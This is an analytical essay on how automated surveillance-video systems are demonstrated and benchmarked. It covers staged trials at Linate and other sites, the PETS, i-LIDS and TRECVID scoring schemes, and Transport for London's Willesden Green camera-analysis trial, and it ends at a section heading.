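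Trevor Pinch's analysis, which Neyland also uses, explains how people get from a test to a conclusion about later use. The two are never identical, so somebody has to judge whether they are similar enough. A demonstrator has to persuade the audience to disregard the differences and accept the demonstrator's criteria for similarity. At Linate, the funders would have had to accept that a bag on matt grey tiles at a quiet time was much like a bag in a crowded, sunlit hall, although the live trial had already given the team strong evidence that it was not.

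The team had tried to set the criteria for the surveillance staff too, by comparing the software's count of suspicious items with theirs. The count turned out to be useless because a system can easily beat a detection target by raising alerts for everything.

Catelijne Coopmans, who studied demonstrations of digital mammography, focuses on what demonstrators reveal and conceal and how they select and prepare their audiences. Her approach suits the funders' demonstration well, because the team first planned to conceal both the employee's role and the mark on the floor, then decided to reveal the employee's role. It suits the demonstrations for ethics experts less well, because the demonstrator himself didn't know what the videos concealed.

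### Was it deception?

Some of the team's preparations look deceptive. The coordinator planned to give the reviewers an excuse for using recordings at the station, and the computer scientists discussed how to hide a mark on the floor. Neyland compares the preparations to art forgery, in which the forger has to supply a believable history as well as the painting. Similarly, the demonstration would be convincing only if the carefully chosen scenes passed for ordinary life at the station and the airport.

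Neyland rejects the view that the staging was simply deception, and he has a point. Every demonstration requires someone to choose a place, a time and equipment, and nobody deliberately chooses conditions in which their system fails. Audiences often know this. The sociologist Wally Smith, whom Neyland cites, found that potential customers may understand a technology's limits well and still be willing to suspend disbelief.

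In *Computers and the Ability to See*, Musik (2014) makes a similar argument from his own experience. He helped two computer scientists in Austria demonstrate a fall-detection camera system at a university exhibition, where his job was to fall onto a mattress. They had two hours to set up. Musik was wearing grey, and one of the two versions of the system could not distinguish him from the grey wall behind him, so they turned the equipment towards a white wall. Then he brushed against a tripod, and they had to calibrate everything again.

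The computer scientists were worried because they had never shown the system to anyone outside their laboratory. They lowered the alert threshold because they preferred a false positive to a missed fall in front of visitors. Their supervisor had advised them to bring a video of the system working in case it failed. Musik had practised in the laboratory and knew how to fall in a way that the software would detect.

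The demonstration worked, and visitors did not learn about these preparations. Musik nevertheless argues that the public was not "deceived or fooled", because the setting required a working system and the computer scientists emphasised what worked. He borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the front stage, where people present themselves to others, and the back stage, where they prepare and can drop the performance.

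Musik's argument holds for his own demonstration because the system could still have failed. Visitors could try it themselves, and it did not register one of them until that person took off a wide coat. The airport demonstration was also live, so the software could have missed the bag, and the funders knew that the event was staged. But to judge how similar it was to normal use, they also needed to know how carefully the team had chosen the spot. The station recordings are harder to defend because the team selected only the correct responses, which left no room for failure. Neyland does not say that anyone explained this to the funders.

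### A stolen painting and no alarm

The sociologist Norma Möllers spent about two years with a German group developing a similar surveillance system. In *The Mundane Politics of 'Security Research'*, Möllers writes that the group's government funding obliged the researchers to turn their results into products or patents. They had promised software that would detect dangerous behaviour. The police officers in the project supplied a list of 43 situations, from drug dealing to suitcase bombs, but could not explain how to recognise them from people's movements.

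A doctoral student whom Möllers calls Robin had to program the detector anyway. At a meeting with the funder's representatives, he whispered to her that he was scared of having to add even more problematic functions. He eventually adapted seagull-tracking software to flag anyone whose path differed markedly from most other people's, though he was clear that this was not the same as detecting danger.

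The group had no station or airport to work in and had to set up its equipment again for each demonstration. At one venue, the researchers could only tie the cameras to columns with string, using foam to protect the columns. The cameras vibrated, and the software registered the vibration as movement across the whole picture. Builders also changed the floor tile pattern a few days before the demonstration.

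A professor took a painting from its easel while police officers, company representatives and the funder watched. This should have triggered an alarm, but nothing happened. One of the researchers joked that this was also a chance to see work in progress. The group later explained that tiny formatting errors in messages between programs, such as a missing hyphen, could stop an alert from reaching the screen.

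Neyland and Möllers distinguish two responses to such failures. Developers can tinker with the code, looking for errors and trying replacements, or they can produce a "contained effect" by controlling the surroundings until the system works. The German group mostly tinkered and the ADDPRIV team mostly controlled the surroundings, but both did some of each. The German group, for example, held a second demonstration in a university hall under controlled conditions.

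A contained effect also gives developers an explanation for later failures. After their success, the ADDPRIV team criticised existing terminals for their low ceilings, poor lighting, unsuitable floors and outdated cameras, all of which they could blame if the system failed elsewhere. The same list would have helped a buyer see what conditions the system needed, but few airports could have met them.

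Möllers (2015), in *Forschen im Kontext von Videoüberwachung*, concludes that the German group's demonstrations and presentations helped the researchers appear as the entrepreneurial scientists their funder wanted, while much of their daily work followed their own academic interests. The demonstrations and presentations did not establish that the system was useful, and it was ultimately unsuitable for commercial use.

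### The search for a market

Musik cites a magazine report on Viewdle, an American firm that showed face recognition on a mobile phone at a Las Vegas trade fair in 2011. Viewdle had already raised $10 million from large companies to develop the software, but the version it showed was built for the fair and did not yet work in ordinary use.

The consultancy behind ADDPRIV also looked for investors. It wrote an "Exploitation Report" using market research it had bought and figures it found online. The report forecast that the market for analysing surveillance video would grow by 15.6% a year between 2010 and 2016, making it about 2.4 times as large. The consultancy favoured Canada and Europe, where interest in privacy was growing, over the United States, where it thought the market was saturated. The report also listed 44 competitors and described their systems as inferior.

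The sales argument relied heavily on deleting data, which would save storage costs for governments that were cutting budgets and help customers comply more easily with new data protection rules. This was optimistic, given that the secure erase module had left orphan frames behind and the transport companies in the project seemed to be losing interest in privacy. The document left out all evidence of how well the technology worked.

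Neyland analyses it as an example of performativity, the idea that a description can help bring about what it describes. If enough investors had believed in the market for the system, their money might have created it, but he does not report that anybody invested.

The public record on CORDIS similarly describes a system that determines relevant information "automatically, accurately and reliably". Its longer summary lists faster reactions and lower storage needs as benefits for managers. For citizens, the stated benefit is objectivity, because the system leaves decisions to technology instead of people, although at Linate it had misidentified sections of wall as abandoned luggage.

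## Benchmarks filmed in real stations and airports

Test results from Gatwick Airport suggest that ADDPRIV's 2,654 alerts at Linate reflected a general problem rather than one team's bad engineering. *2011 TRECVID Workshop* (Michel, Fiscus and Over, 2011) lists 45 scores from nine research groups that ran their software on airport recordings while ADDPRIV was under way. A system that never raised an alert would have scored better than 38 of the 45.

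### Staged bags in real stations

Results on earlier benchmarks had been more encouraging. In 2006 PETS, a series of workshops on tracking and surveillance software, released recordings of seven left-luggage scenes at a busy British railway station. Software was supposed to raise an alert if a bag stood unattended for more than 30 seconds. *Detecting Abandoned Luggage Items in a Public Space* describes a method that tracked people and objects, then used their tracks to work out whether someone had left a bag behind. It succeeded in six of the seven scenes. With so few scenes, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to nearly 100%, and the recordings are too short to estimate how many false alerts a guard would get in a day.

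The UK Home Office built a much larger benchmark, i-LIDS, to help government bodies choose products. According to the Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011), the abandoned baggage footage came from two fixed cameras in an underground station, one on a platform and one in a walkway. The footage came in three sets of about 24 hours each. Developers could obtain two, and the Home Office kept the third for its own tests. Actors left the bags, and the recordings covered quiet, medium and busy periods.

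An object counted as abandoned if its owner put it down, left the detection area and stayed away for more than 60 seconds. This is easier to judge than ADDPRIV's rule, which depended on the distance between a person and a bag. The objects ranged from a family suitcase to a newspaper or a drinks can, so some alerts counted as correct even though station staff would consider them irrelevant.

The Home Office played the recordings into each manufacturer's equipment as a live video signal. The system had ten seconds to respond to each event, and the testers ignored the first five minutes of every sequence. They combined the detection rate *r* and the precision *p* into one score:

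F1 = (1 + α) × r × p ÷ (r + α × p)

The weight α depended on the task. For alerting a guard it was 0.35, which made precision matter more. For choosing which video to record it was 35, because a false positive would waste only some storage and a reviewer's time later. A detector that catches 90% of abandoned objects with a precision of 50% scores 0.57 for alerting and 0.88 for recording. A detector with those two rates swapped scores 0.75 and 0.51, so which detector is better depends on the task.

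Manufacturers needed a score of at least 0.7 on the public test set to apply. The actual pass marks were higher and secret. The Home Office reported that some systems had met certain government requirements, but a buyer could not tell from a pass how many false alerts to expect. Manufacturers could also tune their systems to each camera view in the test, so a pass was weak evidence of how a system would perform at any other station.

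### A hundred hours at Gatwick

The Home Office filmed the Gatwick recordings without actors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used them in TRECVID, its annual series of tests for video software. *The TRECVid 2008 Event Detection Evaluation*, by Rose, Fiscus and colleagues, describes the first year of the surveillance task. Five fixed cameras covered a controlled access door, two waiting areas, a lift and a transit area. Each camera recorded for about two hours a day on ten days, which gave 100 hours of video in total. Teams developed their software on half of the video, and NIST tested the software on the other half.

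Annotators marked every example they saw of ten events, such as people running, pointing, embracing or putting a phone to their ear. Abandoned luggage was not one of the ten. The closest event was someone putting down an object, which is only the first step in abandoning it.

Rose and colleagues argue that earlier tests used so little data, and constrained the task so heavily, that they greatly overstated what the software could do. The Gatwick results support this, but they can't be compared directly with those from PETS or i-LIDS because they are based on different events and a different scoring rule.

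### The detection cost score

For each event, a system had to report when it started and ended, how confident the system was, and whether to count it as a detection. NIST matched each report with at most one real event. Real events without a match were misses, and reports without a match were false positives. The score was a cost, so lower was better:

cost = share of real events missed + 0.005 × false positives per hour of video

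The 0.005 arises because NIST weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false positive and assumed that each kind of event happened 20 times an hour. Dividing 1 by 10 × 20 gives 0.005. In an example from Michel and colleagues, a system finds two of the four events in an hour of video and raises one false positive. Its score is 0.5 for the misses plus 0.005 for the false positive, or 0.505.

A perfect system scores 0, and the score has no upper limit. A system that reports nothing scores 1, because it misses every event but raises no false positives. A system that finds every event also scores 1 if it raises 200 false positives an hour.

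The assumption of 20 events an hour strongly affects the detection cost. If the Linate trial used nine cameras, the detector raised about 49 false alerts per camera per hour, which would add only 0.25 to its cost. If it had also found all six suspicious items, it would have scored better than nearly every system in the Gatwick tests. But the trial had only six items in 54 hours of video, and with that frequency in the formula, the cost would be about 44.

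### Results from 2008 to 2011

Sixteen teams entered in 2008, and seven of the ten events were still in use in 2011. This table gives the lowest cost any team achieved for each event:

| Event | Times per hour, 2011 | Lowest cost, 2008 | Lowest cost, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift opens but the person waiting doesn't enter | not tested | 0.0003 | not tested |
| Someone goes the wrong way through a controlled door | not tested | 0.354 | not tested |
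| Someone takes a picture | not tested | 0.852 | not tested |
| Someone runs | 7 | 0.851 | 0.837 |
| Someone embraces another person | 11 | 0.990 | 0.866 |
| Someone leaves a group | 12 | 0.973 | 0.881 |
| People meet | 29 | 0.998 | 0.972 |
| Someone points | 70 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Someone puts down an object | 41 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Someone puts a phone to their ear | 13 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

These figures overstate the systems' performance, because NIST calculated them after the test using the best possible threshold for each system. With the thresholds the teams had chosen, the lowest cost in 2011 for detecting someone putting down an object was 1.001, slightly worse than the 1 a system would get by reporting nothing. The highest cost for any event was 4.88, for pointing. Missed events can add at most 1 to the cost, so that system must have raised at least 776 false positives an hour.

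Even the better scores don't show how many events a system found or how many false positives it produced. A cost of 0.837 for running could mean that a system found 16% of the runners with no false positives, or 30% with about 27 false positives an hour.

The two years are only roughly comparable because NIST changed the test footage in 2009. NIST then kept the new footage for several years, and many teams returned, so some of their progress may have come from familiarity with it. Michel and colleagues saw improvement on most events but concluded that the problem was not solved.

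### Why some events stayed hard

The teams clearly succeeded only on the lift event. The best system had a cost of 0.0003, which means it found every case and raised about three false positives in 50 hours. The event could only happen in one place, in front of a door in a fixed position, and the people looked large in the picture. Going the wrong way through the controlled door was also tied to one spot. Rose and colleagues add that software for detecting people, movement and opening doors already existed. Even so, the average cost across the 12 entries for the lift event was 0.719, so some systems did poorly on an easy event.

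The other events could happen anywhere in view of any of the cameras, and a person close to a camera looked much larger than one far away. Most of these events also required software to follow an arm or recognise a small object. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference, because the software did much better on running, the rarest event in 2011, than on pointing, the most common.

An unfamiliar building does not explain the scores either, because the development and test footage came from the same cameras. Rose and colleagues simulated a random detector for people meeting, and all but one of the teams beat it, although most of them still did worse than a system that reported nothing.

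People also found the task difficult. Annotators looking for five events at once missed about half of them. In a later small study they looked for only three, and their detection rate for people putting down objects rose more than fivefold. Some of the "false positives" could therefore have been real events the annotators had missed. To check, NIST had people review the most likely candidates. They found 185 more events, which increased the total by 2.5% and barely changed the average cost. Annotators still outperformed the software at spotting people meeting.

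### People filter the results

From 2012, NIST also let teams have a person remove wrong detections from the software's results. Seven teams entered both versions in 2013, and six of them lowered their cost by 1% to 84% with a person's help, according to NIST's *2013 TRECVID Workshop* (2013). The large reductions don't necessarily show that the person filtered well, because a team with a cost above 1 could lower it to 1 by deleting every detection. Filtering also can't recover an event that the software never reported.

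By 2014 NIST was using software to help label new footage. Michel and Joy (2014), in *2014 TRECVID Workshop*, explain that four groups with good past results first ran their systems on eight hours of unlabeled video. Reviewers then checked the 3,264 candidates that at least two systems had flagged. Only 570 were real, so more than four in five were false alarms even though systems had agreed on them. A second round, using that year's entries, brought the confirmed total to 880.

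This saved a lot of work but may have made later detection rates look too high. Michel and Joy warn that if no system detects an event and nobody watches the whole recording, the event never enters the list of right answers, so no system is marked down for missing it.

The best results improved over the years, but false positives remained common. Michel (2015), in *2015 TRECVID Workshop*, compares systems from 2014 and 2015 on test sets of 9 to 11 hours. One system found 36 embraces with 90 false positives, a precision of 29%. Another found 61 with 3,022 false positives, a precision of 2%. By NIST's weighting, the 25 extra embraces would have justified a few hundred more false positives, but the system raised nearly 3,000 more. For running, two systems each made 8 correct detections, one with 26 false positives and the other with 2,026. The second system's precision was 0.4%, close to the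 0.2% that ADDPRIV's detector would have had at Linate if it had found all six items.

NIST ran the task for the tenth time in 2017, with seven teams. A successor, ActEV (2020), added tracking of the people and objects involved and used a different video collection.

### What a recording leaves out

The Gatwick footage contained much of what makes airports difficult for algorithms: crowds, clutter, people blocking one another from view, and long stretches in which nothing relevant happens.

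But rare events need a lot of footage. NIST used a rule of thumb that a test should produce at least 30 errors for its error rate to be reasonably precise. By that standard, 50 hours was too short to test detection of people taking pictures or going the wrong way through the door. Abandoned luggage is much rarer. Szwoch's live detector found one real abandoned bag for every 144 hours of video. If a system missed 20% of such bags, collecting 30 misses would take 150 bags, or about two and a half years of video from one camera, which is a good reason to use actors.

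Like other tests on recorded images, the Gatwick test left out network faults, shifted cameras and the staff who receive the alerts. Software could also process the video several times before reporting anything, but a guard needs an alert while the bag's owner is still nearby. The i-LIDS tests had stricter timing rules, but they too ended when the equipment signalled an alert.

### Newer benchmarks of surveillance video

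The Gatwick scores are old, and a current model might do far better on the same footage. Recent research often tests a different task, deciding whether something abnormal happens in a video. *VESSI* (2026), a paper about using models that handle both images and text in investigations, discusses one such benchmark, VANE-Bench. In that benchmark, nine video-language models answered questions about abnormal events in artificial and real videos, including footage of crimes. *VESSI* considers the results useful evidence of what general models can do, but notes that the benchmark does not define a working surveillance system.

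*Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) uses an even simpler question. Under its basic prompt, a model should output 1 if a video shows "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior" and 0 if it doesn't. NIST had asked for start and end times and had defined each event in writing. With only a 1, a guard doesn't know what happened or when, and the result depends on how the model interprets "abnormal."

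A low error rate per clip can still mean many false alerts, as with the per-frame rate at Linate. If a model wrongly output 1 for 1% of ordinary ten-second clips, 500 cameras would produce 1,800 false alerts an hour.

The share of abnormal footage in a benchmark also affects precision. In the four datasets that Rashidi used, it ranged from 5.9% to 82% of the test frames. A system that flagged every frame would have a precision of 82% on one dataset and 5.9% on another, without distinguishing abnormal frames from normal ones. Even 5.9% is high for a working terminal. If every bag that Szwoch's live system found had stayed in view for a full hour, the bags would have appeared in less than 1% of the video.

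Rashidi also points out that the labels in these datasets mark unusual events, such as a bicycle on a walkway or a person running, which are not necessarily dangerous. At Gatwick, people ran about seven times per hour of video. A perfect detector of running would have alerted staff about every nine minutes for each camera, probably mostly to passengers who were late.

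## A year of camera analysis at Willesden Green station

From October 2022 to September 2023, software analysed camera images at Willesden Green, a London Underground station, and raised more than 44,000 alerts. Unlike the Gatwick benchmark, this live trial depended on staff having time to read the alerts and on equipment that kept running. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, described the trial in *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, which it marked as restricted. The review openly reports that equipment broke and staff lost interest, but it is much vaguer about how often the software was right.

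### Why TfL chose a small station

The project began in February 2021, when the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 presented the idea to a TfL group responsible for reducing passenger injuries. The company had built a similar system for Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, and TfL thought the results from Waterloo and two other sites were promising. Network Rail also warned that its engineers had run into several problems working in a large central London station, and that new cameras had added greatly to the cost.

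TfL therefore looked for a smaller station with many passengers and few staff, where it could use the existing cameras. It chose Willesden Green from a shortlist of three. Before the pandemic, the station had about 25,000 entries and exits a day. It has no lift, and one main staircase leads to the platforms. Its analogue cameras were about 20 years old and had never been moved. TfL left them in place and did not add any.

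The old cameras made detection harder, but Willesden Green was otherwise a fairly easy place to start. TfL describes stations of this type as quiet outside peak hours, when fewer people block the view. Success there would not have shown that the system could work at a busier station such as Waterloo.

*Test tube*, O'Malley's article for *The House* magazine, describes an earlier and much simpler TfL test at Blackhorse Road station in late 2019. Its only purpose was to measure queues at the ticket barriers, using a single type of camera, so that staff or the system itself could reverse the direction of a barrier. The live test lasted just under two weeks.

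### Thirty things to look for

The software at Willesden Green had to look for 30 kinds of event, including people on the track, weapons, puddles, prams, vaping and animals without a lead. The Gatwick benchmark had covered only ten, and most of the teams' software had failed on most of them. TfL began with 77 "use cases", or situations in which the software might help, and rated 33 of them as high or medium priority. After discussions with station staff and specialists, it kept 11, most of which covered several events, each with its own detector.

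An encoder sent pictures from 24 cameras to a computer in the station. Software from Integration Wizards, a partner of O2, analysed the pictures every tenth of a second, following people's body movements and looking for objects. Most detectors worked only inside a "region of interest" that the team had marked on the picture, because the image quality was too poor for reliable detection across the whole view.

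Many detectors also had a time limit. Passengers could sit on a bench for 10 minutes, stay in the ticket hall for 15 minutes, or stand over the yellow line on the platform for 30 seconds before the software raised an alert. TfL based some of these limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network.

Each alert appeared on a dashboard with one or more pictures in which the software had blurred all faces. The main users were the station's customer service supervisors, who could mark an alert as "valid (action required)", "valid (no action required)" or "invalid". The second option was for alerts that were correct but needed no response, such as one for a member of staff in a restricted area. According to TfL's design principles, the software could tell staff from customers, so alerts about staff should have been rare.

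TfL did not say in advance how accurate any detector had to be. Its data protection assessment for the project lists the success criteria as "to be confirmed", and the final review gives none.

### Staff act out the events

Before launching each detector, the team spent days at the station acting out the behaviour it was supposed to find, in what TfL calls "simulations". For the "person on floor" detector, a member of staff walked down the stairs and fell. The software drew a green box around each person on the screen, and the box around the staff member turned red after the fall. The team staged the more alarming events while the station was closed. A firearms officer from the British Transport Police carried a machete and a handgun to different parts of the station, and others acted as people on the track.

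The simulations supplied training examples and let the team check whether an alert reached the dashboard. Because the examples came from the station's own cameras, the software learned to recognise falls from those angles, in those colours and at that resolution. This should have avoided much of the distribution shift that affects a detector trained elsewhere. Training on each station's own footage also makes expansion expensive, since TfL expects that further stations would need further simulations.

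The people who acted out the training examples also acted out the tests, so a detector could learn how TfL's staff fall over and still miss a passenger who slumps against a wall. In experiments by Schneider and colleagues, models trained on staged falls did far worse on real ones. The detector at Willesden Green did find several passengers who had really fallen and needed help, so some of what it learned from staged falls applied to real ones, but the number of falls it missed is unknown.

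There is even less evidence on weapons detection. The detector raised six alerts, all presumably from the simulations, since TfL says there were no reported weapons alerts or incidents. This suggests the detector seldom mistook an umbrella or a phone for a gun, but it is little evidence of whether the detector would notice a real, half-hidden knife in a rush-hour crowd.

The team also checked CCTV recordings for events the software had missed. TfL could have used these checks and the simulations to calculate a detection rate for each detector, but the review doesn't contain any such rates.

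### What the alerts counted

Transport for London gives these totals for the main types of alert:

| Type of alert | Number | What TfL did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 | Not shown to station staff |
| Unauthorised access | just over 7,000 | Sent to supervisors |
| Safeguarding | over 4,500 | Sent to supervisors, who acknowledged 36% |
| People with prams | 4,276 | Kept for planning |
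| Crime and antisocial behaviour | 720 | Sent to supervisors, who acknowledged 63% |
| People with excessive luggage | 226 | Kept for planning |
| Stranded passengers | 127 | Sent to supervisors |
| Unattended items | 76 | Sent to supervisors |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | Sent to supervisors |

These figures count alerts rather than events. They include alerts from the simulations, which TfL admits makes some of the figures look high, but it doesn't say how many to subtract. It also gives no overall precision, so readers can't work out how many of the 44,000 alerts were correct.

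Two detectors produced nine-tenths of the safeguarding alerts, with 2,194 for people over the yellow line and 1,953 for people sitting on benches. Leaning over the platform edge, which is probably more urgent, triggered only 39.

Unattended items triggered only 76 alerts, or one every five days, while the ADDPRIV detector at Linate raised about one every ten minutes. TfL calls the results promising and says that staff investigated some of the items. The lower rate may well reflect progress, since the two systems are a decade apart. But 76 alerts could come from a precise detector or from one that missed most bags. The review doesn't specify how long an item had to be unattended to trigger an alert, how many of the 76 were staged, or how many bags passengers left behind.

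Fare evasion figures are also hard to interpret, because the team retrained the software during the trial. They watched hours of recordings to find evaders it had missed and retrained it on those cases, after which the number of alerts rose sharply. The system raised 3,341 fare evasion alerts in May 2023 and 3,802 in June, but a manager couldn't tell from the monthly totals alone whether more people were dodging fares or the software was catching more of them.

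### Bicycles, families and train drivers

Some detectors failed because the software could not tell similar objects apart. TfL wanted alerts for unfolded bikes and e-scooters, but the software could not distinguish an unfolded folding bike from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter. These distinctions are difficult to make with footage from a 20-year-old camera. The two detectors produced 644 alerts, many of them false, and TfL switched both off after several months of adjustments. Station staff had not raised bikes or scooters as a concern, but TfL had added them to find out whether the technology could detect them.

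At the ticket gates, the software correctly detected "tailgating", in which two people pass through a gate together. But many of the pairs were parents with children, and the alerts peaked when children travelled to and from school. Better recognition would not have helped, because the rule counted anyone who followed closely behind another person as avoiding a fare. TfL marked these alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore tailgaters shorter than the gate.

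The rule for the platform-end gates had a similar flaw. Crossing one normally means a passenger is heading somewhere dangerous. But some trains terminate at Willesden Green, and the driver and station staff have to make sure everyone has got off. At one gate, the software correctly detected the driver every time. TfL had not realised how often this happened, and removed that gate from the trial. Platform-end gates still produced 62% of the roughly 7,000 unauthorised-access alerts. The rest came from folding gates that close off two platforms.

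TfL launched its litter detector first and reported that it was very accurate. It found newspapers and paper cups left by passengers. The station already had a regular cleaning schedule, so supervisors had little reason to act on these alerts, and the number of them was annoying. TfL switched this detector off too. The alerts were irrelevant, and more accurate software would only have produced more of them.

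TfL lacked enough training data to detect aggression, so it used a detector for raised arms, a gesture that often accompanies violence. People raise their arms for many reasons, and O'Malley notes that this sometimes caused false positives. The detector would also miss a kick or a spoken threat. However, a member of staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to call for help. The detector produced 66 alerts. Staff reported no workplace violence at the station during the trial, so TfL never found out whether the alarm would work in an emergency.

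Direct sun on a camera also led to detection errors, and strong shadows across the benches affected some detectors. TfL doesn't say how often either happened, or how many of the 1,953 bench alerts were for shadows. It recommends modern digital cameras for any future system and says that some cameras may need to be moved, because positions that suit a human observer don't always suit the software.

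Most of the remedies narrowed what the system detected. TfL switched off three detectors, excluded a platform gate and left short people out of the tailgating rule. Night staff asked TfL to switch off everything except the track detector while the station was closed, since they knew who was in the building, and TfL agreed. These decisions were sensible, but each created a case the system was certain to miss. For example, an intruder who used the excluded gate would no longer trigger an alert.

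### Power, data and frames

Power and network faults, rather than recognition errors, caused several of the worst interruptions. Tests of the station's fire panel cut the power, and a network switch returned to its original settings. The design included a backup battery, but the contractor had not installed it as planned. On another occasion the system was offline for several days, and engineers visited the station repeatedly before discovering that the router's SIM card had reached its data limit. Virgin Media O2 made the data allowance unlimited.

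In September 2022, just before the official start, the dashboard failed many times a day for several weeks because the encoder was sending frames in bursts. In ten minutes, the station computer received about 4 million frames from its 24 cameras, about 12 times the expected 330,000. It accepted them all, ran out of memory and stopped processing. After a while the system recovered by itself and then failed again.

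The most instructive fault was in one of the computer's two graphics processors, the chips that ran the detection software. The system appeared to be online, but expected alerts did not arrive. The team took a few days to notice, and the supplier had to replace the whole computer.

A fault like this is dangerous because a failed detector looks the same as a quiet station. Because of the outages, TfL created reports showing whether each camera was online and how many frames per second the system was processing. The staged tests could also reveal a silent failure, but only on the days someone ran them.

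Any estimate of the detection rate should account for these interruptions. If a system detects 90% of falls while it is running but is offline for a tenth of the time, it detects only 81% overall. TfL does not say how long the system was down in total.

### What supervisors did with the alerts

The supervisors already had several applications to watch and only one desktop screen in their office. TfL gave them access to the system on their own iPads and later fixed a large iPad next to the screen so that they would see new alerts. The project team briefed more than 20 supervisors in person, wrote guides and often worked at the station. Nas Ali, one of the station's managers, helped to define the detectors, ran many of the simulations and encouraged colleagues to use the system.

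Using the dashboard was voluntary, as TfL had agreed with the trade unions, and 25 supervisors and managers tried it. Some became advocates and used it on every shift. Others worked at Willesden Green only occasionally and forgot their login details or how the system worked. A small group did not want to use it.

According to Transport for London, the system acknowledged 25,000 of the 44,000 alerts automatically and sent more than 19,000 to supervisors, an average of 55 a day. If the station was open 19 hours a day, that is about one every 20 minutes. Staff acknowledged over 60% of the alerts sent to them, but the number they acknowledged fell in the later months.

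These totals do not quite match the counts by type. The alerts for fare evasion, prams and luggage, which TfL had not meant to send to station staff, add up to about 30,500, not 25,000. The 19,000 may include some fare evasion alerts, because TfL had planned for its ticket inspectors to acknowledge them and gave up when there were too many. In that case, supervisors received fewer than 55 alerts a day.

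Supervisors acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which TfL had designed partly to prevent suicides. If the overall rate was 60%, they acknowledged about 68% of the other alerts. Supervisors may have seen some alerts without acknowledging them, since they could glance at the iPad and make an announcement without touching the screen. But most safeguarding alerts were for people on benches or over the yellow line, and supervisors could easily have stopped paying attention to them.

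This is usually called alert fatigue, where people respond less as alerts that need no action accumulate. It probably contributed to the decline at Willesden Green, given the complaints about litter, but the evidence is not strong. Changes in the rota, lost passwords and the novelty wearing off could have had the same effect. TfL does not compare supervisors who received many useless alerts with those who received few.

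Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average response time. TfL therefore made the system acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour. This must have lowered the average by removing the slowest responses, but it did not make anybody respond faster. An acknowledgement in a log is poor evidence that a person paid attention to the alert unless the log also records who or what acknowledged it.

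TfL suggests making the system an essential part of supervisors' equipment at future stations and connecting it to their other applications. Connecting it seems the better-founded idea. Compulsory use would raise the acknowledgement rate, but supervisors can acknowledge an alert without thinking about it.

### Were nearly half the alerts false?

Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI surveillance cameras keep getting it wrong* reports that nearly half of the 44,000 alerts were "false or misdirected". TfL's review does not support this. The claim most likely comes from misreading the share of alerts sent to supervisors in real time (19,000, or 43%), which does not measure accuracy.

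The article adds that staff received those alerts because the software could not tell appearance from intent, not because there were real problems. This explanation fits the alerts about families at the ticket gates, but some alerts were for passengers who had fallen over or entered areas closed to the public.

TfL's own figure, by contrast, makes the alerts look too accurate. According to a presentation attached to its review, staff recorded only 1% of alerts as invalid, which would suggest a precision of 99%. But supervisors never judged the alerts they didn't acknowledge, and nobody routinely checked those the system acknowledged itself, so staff can have judged only about 11,400 alerts, roughly a quarter of the total. They could also mark a useless alert as "valid (no action required)".

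Even among the alerts that staff did judge, the 1% marked invalid, or 190 of 19,000, looks too low. TfL says that the bike and scooter detectors produced high numbers of false alerts. If supervisors acknowledged 63% of those detectors' 644 alerts, as they did for the crime category as a whole, they judged about 400. Marking only half of these as invalid would account for all 190, even if no other detector made a mistake. Supervisors probably often pressed whichever button cleared the alert.

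The true share of false alerts is therefore unknown, and it must have varied greatly between detectors. An average would mean little because fare evasion accounts for well over half of the alerts, so accurate fare-evasion alerts could hide a fall detector that was nearly always wrong.

The headline of City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* (2026) attributes the flagging of children at the ticket gates to a police trial of face recognition, but the article says it happened in earlier trials on the Underground, at stations including Willesden Green. The software in those trials did not recognise faces, so its errors about who was walking behind whom are not evidence about a system that compares faces with a watchlist.

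### TfL's case for the system

TfL considered the trial a success, and parts of its case are persuasive. Supervisors learned of falls they might not have seen, and sent colleagues to help when passengers entered closed areas or went onto the track. The software detected people sitting on the platform with their legs over the edge. It also alerted staff early to people sleeping rough or begging at the entrances, so they could monitor the situation and offer help.

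Wheelchair alerts addressed a problem that staff had described. The next station, Kilburn, has step-free access, and some wheelchair users arrived at Willesden Green expecting a lift. A supervisor who received an alert could send someone to meet them. The counts of prams could help TfL decide which stations should get step-free access, and an occasional error matters little for this purpose.

Supervisors responded to more than 300 alerts by making an extra announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line. If all of these alerts came from the yellow-line detector, staff made an announcement for about one in seven of its alerts. An announcement takes almost no effort, so even a detector with modest precision could be worthwhile here. Such a detector would be harder to justify if staff had to go to the platform for every alert.

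The group that first considered the idea wanted fewer injuries, but TfL's review does not compare injuries during the trial with those in earlier years or at similar stations. It says that announcements increased greatly but does not give the earlier number. Supervisors would also have learned of some of the incidents without the alerts, from their own screens or from passengers. The trial shows that the alerts were sometimes useful, but it does not show how much safer they made the station.

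### A thousand alerts and a handful of reports

TfL and the unions agreed at the start not to send fare evasion alerts to station staff, because confronting a fare dodger can lead to violence. After six months, TfL extended the project for another six, mainly to find out whether the system could help catch persistent fare dodgers. It considered moving to a station with more fare evasion but stayed at Willesden Green.

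With the extension, TfL stopped blurring the faces of apparent fare evaders and asked for a way to keep pictures of repeat offenders beyond the usual 14 days. The system still had no face recognition, so a person had to match the faces.

The process began when a member of staff saw someone evade a fare and filed a report. An inspector then searched the dashboard for an alert at the same time and place, and asked the member of staff to confirm that the pictures showed the right person. The inspector then looked for the same face in other alerts and linked them. If the offender passed through at, say, seven o'clock every weekday morning, inspectors could wait at the gates. TfL required the initial report because an alert alone would not count as proof of an offence, and any prosecution would rest on its employees' witness statements.

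The software raised thousands of alerts a month, but staff filed only a handful of reports, too few to build a case against any repeat offender before the six months ended. Staff probably had too little time to file more. TfL's records showed that the gates sometimes stood open because too few staff were available. TfL had chosen Willesden Green partly because it had few staff, but this phase required more of their time. Hostility to the technology does not explain the lack of reports, because staff had supported the plan and were frustrated by fare evasion.

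### What TfL has done since

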